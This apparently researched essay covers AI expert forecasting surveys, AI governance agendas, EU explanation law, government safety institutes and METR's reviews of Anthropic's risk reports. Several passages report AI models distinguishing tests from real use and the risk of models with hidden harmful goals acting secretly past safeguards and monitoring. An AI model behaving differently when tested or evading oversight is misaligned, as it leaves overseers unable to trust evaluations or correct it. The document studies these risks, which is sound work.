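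| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the sample and response rate for the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates of all three surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a fourth survey followed in 2024, and its results were still to come in October 2025.

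An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines doing every job is about 70 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, including one that respondents expected to be among the last automated, and these may have made the difficulties of automation more vivid. Also, only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

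The question's format also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the others gave the chance of it within 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The published date combines both groups' answers.

Combining the answers can also hide disagreement. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. If half the experts were certain about 2035 and half about 2095, the average would reach 50% in 2035, a date half of them thought impossible. The larger sample in 2023 made the estimate of the average more precise, but the respondents had not come closer to agreeing.

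### Who answers, and in what words

In 2023, 38% of respondents to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction. One reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but they could compare only known characteristics, not the opinions of people who didn't reply. If people who saw at least a 10% chance of such outcomes were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would still be about 23%.

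Wording can make a far larger difference when the chances are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey that asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered as "1 in X", and were shown examples such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Many of the first group probably used 5% to mean "small". AI Impacts' survey gave medians of 5% or 10% depending on the question, including 5% for extremely bad outcomes, but all of these questions asked for percentages.

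The share of surveyed researchers who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Russell had warned that an advanced system may follow a request literally but miss its intention, and most respondents in 2023 thought this was at least a very important problem. However, they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

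The surveyed researchers were pessimistic about explanation. When asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, 61% put the chance below 40%, and only 20% thought it likely. They were also worried about present harms, with 86% saying that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 71% saying the same of AI worsening inequality. The same group gave extinction a noticeable probability, so concerns about present harms and extinction evidently compete less sharply than the dispute over them suggests.

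### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round with 58 superforecasters and 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The median expert forecast was 2050, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. In this round, artificial general intelligence meant a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

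Those dates are for when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which may be some time after it appears. They are also conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The median expert put half of that probability before 2050, so the chance by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). By 2065 it is about 60%, so an even chance falls between 2050 and 2065.

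*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how critics had already caught the institute confusing agreement with probability in an earlier round. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each description of the world in 2030, and the report had presented their answers as probabilities. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a description may think those panellists are mistaken, and so give the description much less than a 23% chance of being right. The institute corrected its text.

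The experts' date for the 2026 milestone is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023 for doing every task, even though the milestone leaves out physical work and so should be easier. The two dates come from different groups of people, and the wording about agreement probably pushed the experts' date back. A third sample, in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, was skewed towards junior AI professionals, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

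Near-term forecasts are easier to check. The same 2026 round asked about METR's measure of the longest software task AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts don't always underestimate progress, since respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 of 18 milestones later than respondents in 2016 had. But most of the progress the 2026 panel expected over eight months arrived within three weeks, which is some reason to think its forecast of 2050 may be too late.

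## From research on societal impacts to laws and institutions

The largest award of 2015 went to Nick Bostrom's policy centre, which was to propose rules for AI. Governments and companies have since written many. Some of these rules can be traced to the early agendas through documents and people's careers, while others only resemble the agendas.

### The Oxford–Cambridge centre and its successors

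The Future of Life Institute's grant proposal, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised policies for governments and industry leaders. It focused explicitly on the long term, when AI systems might exceed human abilities in most areas, and warned that unregulated development could be dangerous. According to Kumar, Bostrom directed both this centre and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

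The institute started a Governance of AI Program in 2017. A year later Allan Dafoe, who worked on the international politics of AI, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) there. GovAI lists the 2017 programme and a research group at Yale as its predecessors, but not Bostrom's 2015 centre. That centre had the same host and much the same subject as GovAI, so the grant may well have helped to build the expertise that GovAI drew on, but this is an inference.

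GovAI became an independent nonprofit in 2021, after DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post that Oxford would not let him combine with his university job. Its former parent, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*. That is about twice the 2015 grant to Bostrom's centre. Open Philanthropy had also funded part of the 2015 round.

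### Dafoe's agenda

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, and published 23 principles that most participants supported. The principles cover all three directions that the 2015 grants had funded. Under them, systems involved in court decisions should give an explanation that a competent person can check, highly autonomous systems should have goals that match human values, and everyone should share in the prosperity that AI creates. Another principle is that developers should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. This concern was newer and became central to the next agenda.

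Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, defined the subject as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. He paired it with AI safety, which he described as the technical question of how people build AI, and he cited both "Research Priorities" and "Concrete Problems" for that side. He divided the research into three clusters:

- The technical landscape covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe.
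- AI politics covers conflicts of interest between companies, governments, the public and researchers.
- Ideal governance covers the values and institutions that people would choose if they could design them freely.

To motivate the work, Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory that expects to reach superhuman ability in fields such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He asked what advice anyone could give the laboratory or its government. He saw four routes to catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, a war between great powers, AI systems with the wrong goals, and competition that forces everybody to give up what they value to keep up.

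He treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. An invented example shows why this matters in a race. Suppose a laboratory can spend six extra months on safety, which would cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1% but also its chance of finishing first from 50% to 20%. If the laboratory would gain 100 by winning and lose 100 in a disaster, the delay lowers its expected loss by 4 but its expected gain by 30, so it hurries. If the whole world would lose 10,000 in the disaster, the delay lowers the world's expected loss by 400. Better engineering does not remove this conflict between the laboratory's interest and the world's, which is why Dafoe thought that without the right institutions it might take a "technical miracle" to get through safely.

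| Subject | "Research Priorities" (2015) | Dafoe's agenda (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and inequality | First heading of the short-term half | About two pages out of some fifty |
| Liability for accidents | Leading legal example | No heading |
| War and weapons | One topic under law and ethics | Part of about seven pages on international security |
| Races between companies or states | No heading | Two headings, on race dynamics and on avoiding or ending a race |
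| Values and institutions | Criteria for judging policies | One of the three clusters |

Dafoe gave jobs less space, but labour displacement comes first in his abstract's list of risks. He explained that he had written for people who give priority to extreme risks, and that markets are less likely to deal with such risks unaided. A student who entered the field through this document would still have found much more on arms races than on wages. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's site (2019), Dafoe later added a fourth heading, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term action.

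The link to the 2015 programme is documented here. In his introduction, Dafoe gives a chance of roughly 10% for radically transformative AI within a decade and 25% within two, based on a survey he ran with Katja Grace and Owain Evans, both 2015 grantees, and others. He warned readers not to treat these forecasts as especially reliable. He also thanked Daniel Dewey, a co-author of "Research Priorities", for a clear statement of the fourth risk.

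### Who owes an explanation

Law on explanations began in data protection rather than in AI safety research. The European Union's data protection directive of 1995 entitled people to know the "logic involved" in automated decisions about them, twenty years before the Puerto Rico conference. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the idea and led to a dispute about what it meant.

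Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation", under which a person could ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. The phrase about obtaining an explanation of a decision appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decisions. Other lawyers answered that general information is hardly meaningful to someone contesting a particular refusal.

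On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely settled whether people can demand an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian, whom the court calls CK, a contract for about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances too weak. The court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach that result. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it. A company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

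That suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed in 2017 as a way to inform people without opening the black box. The words "actually applied" also come close to requiring faithfulness. LIME's formulas only approximate the model, so it is doubtful that a poorly fitting one would satisfy the court.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions that rely on the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

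| | GDPR, as the court reads it | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones with legal or similarly serious effects | Ones with such effects that rely on a listed system, even if a person makes the final decision |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the personal data | The organisation that used the system |
| What it must explain | How it used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

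Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for the listed systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right seems to have kept its original date. But the postponed chapter also contains the rule that makes a system "high-risk", so a company could argue that the right applies to no systems until December 2027. The question may matter less than it appears to, because Article 86 only fills gaps that other EU law leaves, and people refused by a fully automated decision can already use the GDPR.

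Neither law requires anyone to test whether explanations help people, although user studies have found that some of them make decisions worse.

In this case, influence ran mainly from the law to the research. The provision is older than the early agendas, so they cannot have caused it. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who proposed the three grades of evaluation, gave the expected EU rule as one reason to take explanation seriously.

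### Governments start testing

Britain announced the first government AI safety institute in November 2023, at a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own at the same time. These institutes employ technical staff who test leading models, often before release. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, a name that also signals that the government wants to help the industry.

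Several people from the early programme worked for the American and British institutes. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed AI debate with Christiano and Dario Amodei, became chief scientist of the British one. Jade Leung, whom Dafoe thanked in his agenda, went from GovAI to OpenAI and then became the British institute's chief technology officer. These appointments are good evidence that the early field trained people whom governments wanted once the subject became urgent. ChatGPT did more than the early field to create that urgency, by showing ministers what language models could do.

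The Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Bo and colleagues note that the 2025 edition called for better evidence on harm to people, including records of how much damage deepfakes do and experiments on manipulation by AI. The second edition, published in February 2026 with over 100 expert contributors, warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. It also listed labour market effects among the risks. Much like the payroll studies, it found no clear effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers.

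The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025, is closer in form to the 2015 agendas. More than 100 researchers and officials from several countries, including the United States and China, met in April 2025 and agreed on a list of technical problems in three groups: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark took part, and the list again separates specifying the right behaviour from verifying that a system has it. None of its headings covers jobs and wages, which opened the 2015 document. That probably made agreement easier, since rival governments can share methods for testing a model without agreeing on who should receive the profits.

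### What companies promise, and who checks

Leading AI companies also write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The original idea was for companies to promise that if a model showed a dangerous ability in testing, they would have certain safeguards in place before continuing.

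Anthropic loosened that idea in the third version of its policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now promises a roadmap of planned safety work and a risk report every three to six months, and it can change the policy at any time. The blogger concluded that everything depends on trusting the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A promise to stop was never very strong if the company could rewrite it, but the older version at least let outsiders establish whether the company had broken its word. They now have to judge whether a risk report is persuasive.

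The reports therefore need critical readers, and METR has reviewed several of them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's trial run, judged the risk from models acting against people's interests "very low, but not fully negligible". Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, was one of its four authors.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its next report, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the small sample, the vague questions and the counting of one missing answer as a "no". Even a unanimous result is weak evidence in a small survey. If 20% of all staff would answer "yes", there is an 11% chance that ten randomly chosen people would all answer "no" (0.8¹⁰). METR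 agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

The August 2026 report was longer, at 186 pages, and raised the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument on that risk from eight claims. Four of them do most of the work:

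- The models are unlikely to be good at causing harm without anyone noticing.
- The faults that Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
- The models are very unlikely to have severe wrong goals, unknown to Anthropic, that affect their behaviour everywhere.
- If they do have such goals, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim is modest, so the argument depends heavily on the first and the third.

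Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low for the models of July 2026, mainly because those models had limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

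The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of harmful goals, a 2% chance of being able to act on them secretly and a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.06%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to act secretly and nothing else changes, the risk is 1.5%, 25 times as high. A safety argument that relies on what models cannot do stops being valid as they improve. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

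Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut what they wrote. It made no cuts, and they changed none of their conclusions. The veto is still a reason for caution, because readers would not normally hear about a review that a company had stopped.

METR had far more access for its next review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving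 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models.

The terms of such reviews are improving. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were receiving almost the same internal access as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their published analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed them but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. For example, the assessors from Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell them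 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has refused.

Some of this is now law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under both laws, companies make the first assessment of their own models.

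### Tools for checking the rules

"Research Priorities" asked in 2015 whether authorities could verify compliance with a policy on AI. Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues turned that question into a research agenda in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). They define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support effective governance. They sort the problems by the regulator's task, such as assessing a system, gaining access to it or verifying a claim about it, and by whether the task concerns data, computing power, models or their use. Bo and colleagues count this work among the ways the safety field has widened in response to its critics.

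The AI Act's threshold for computing power shows why regulators need such tools. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 800 years to reach that total, while 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can therefore roughly check its declaration. The check is harder if the company trains in several places, rents the chips, or uses most of its computing to run models instead of training them. Nobody can yet confirm from outside that a particular set of chips trained a particular model, so on this point regulators still rely largely on what the company reports.

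### What became of jobs and liability

Economic effects have a small place in these rules. The AI Act treats programs that select, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk, and employers will have to tell staff before using such systems on them. These provisions protect workers from unfair automated decisions but don't prevent automation from replacing them. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unemployment is not on the list, and Anthropic's risk reports, which concern catastrophes, also leave it out. In the United States, New York has asked employers since 2025 to state on their notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, which produces data but gives workers no new rights.

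GovAI continued to work on economics. Its researchers proposed the windfall clause in 2020, and its economics lead was Anton Korinek, who later worked on taxing AI. No government requires AI companies to make such a pledge, but something like it now exists voluntarily, since Amodei lists a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund among the costly things the company has recently done. Economists have worked out which taxes would suit an economy with little paid labour, but legislators have had little reason to hurry while total employment holds up.

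The law has gone further on liability. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute funded Peter Asaro to study the problem that autonomous systems may behave in ways their makers cannot predict, yet cannot be sued because they are not legal persons. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025. But the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can then claim compensation from the maker without proving that the maker was careless, which avoids the question of what the maker could have predicted.

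### Tracing influence

As with the grantees' careers, even a complete chain of documents does not show what would have happened in these cases without the 2015 grants.

The longest chain leads from Christiano to the METR reviews. After his 2015 grant for work on the oversight of machines, he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Beth Barnes led the centre's evaluation team, which Anthropic thanked for its help with the first scaling policy and which became METR in 2023. Barnes wrote the October review with two others. Every step is documented, but the grant would have paid for only a small part of Christiano's work since.

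The influence of direct lobbying is easier to trace. In 2018, California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles by name, though it was not legally binding. The Future of Life Institute also campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, which the European Commission's 2021 draft did not address. The final Act covers them, but ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and by 2023 it was so well known that general-purpose models would have been hard to leave out even without the campaign.

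Interested parties also describe their own roles. Amodei writes that Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53 and argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. GovAI's *About us* lists its contacts with the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress. Both accounts may be accurate, but a meeting with a legislator is only evidence of access. To show influence, a historian would need drafts of the law from before and after the meeting.
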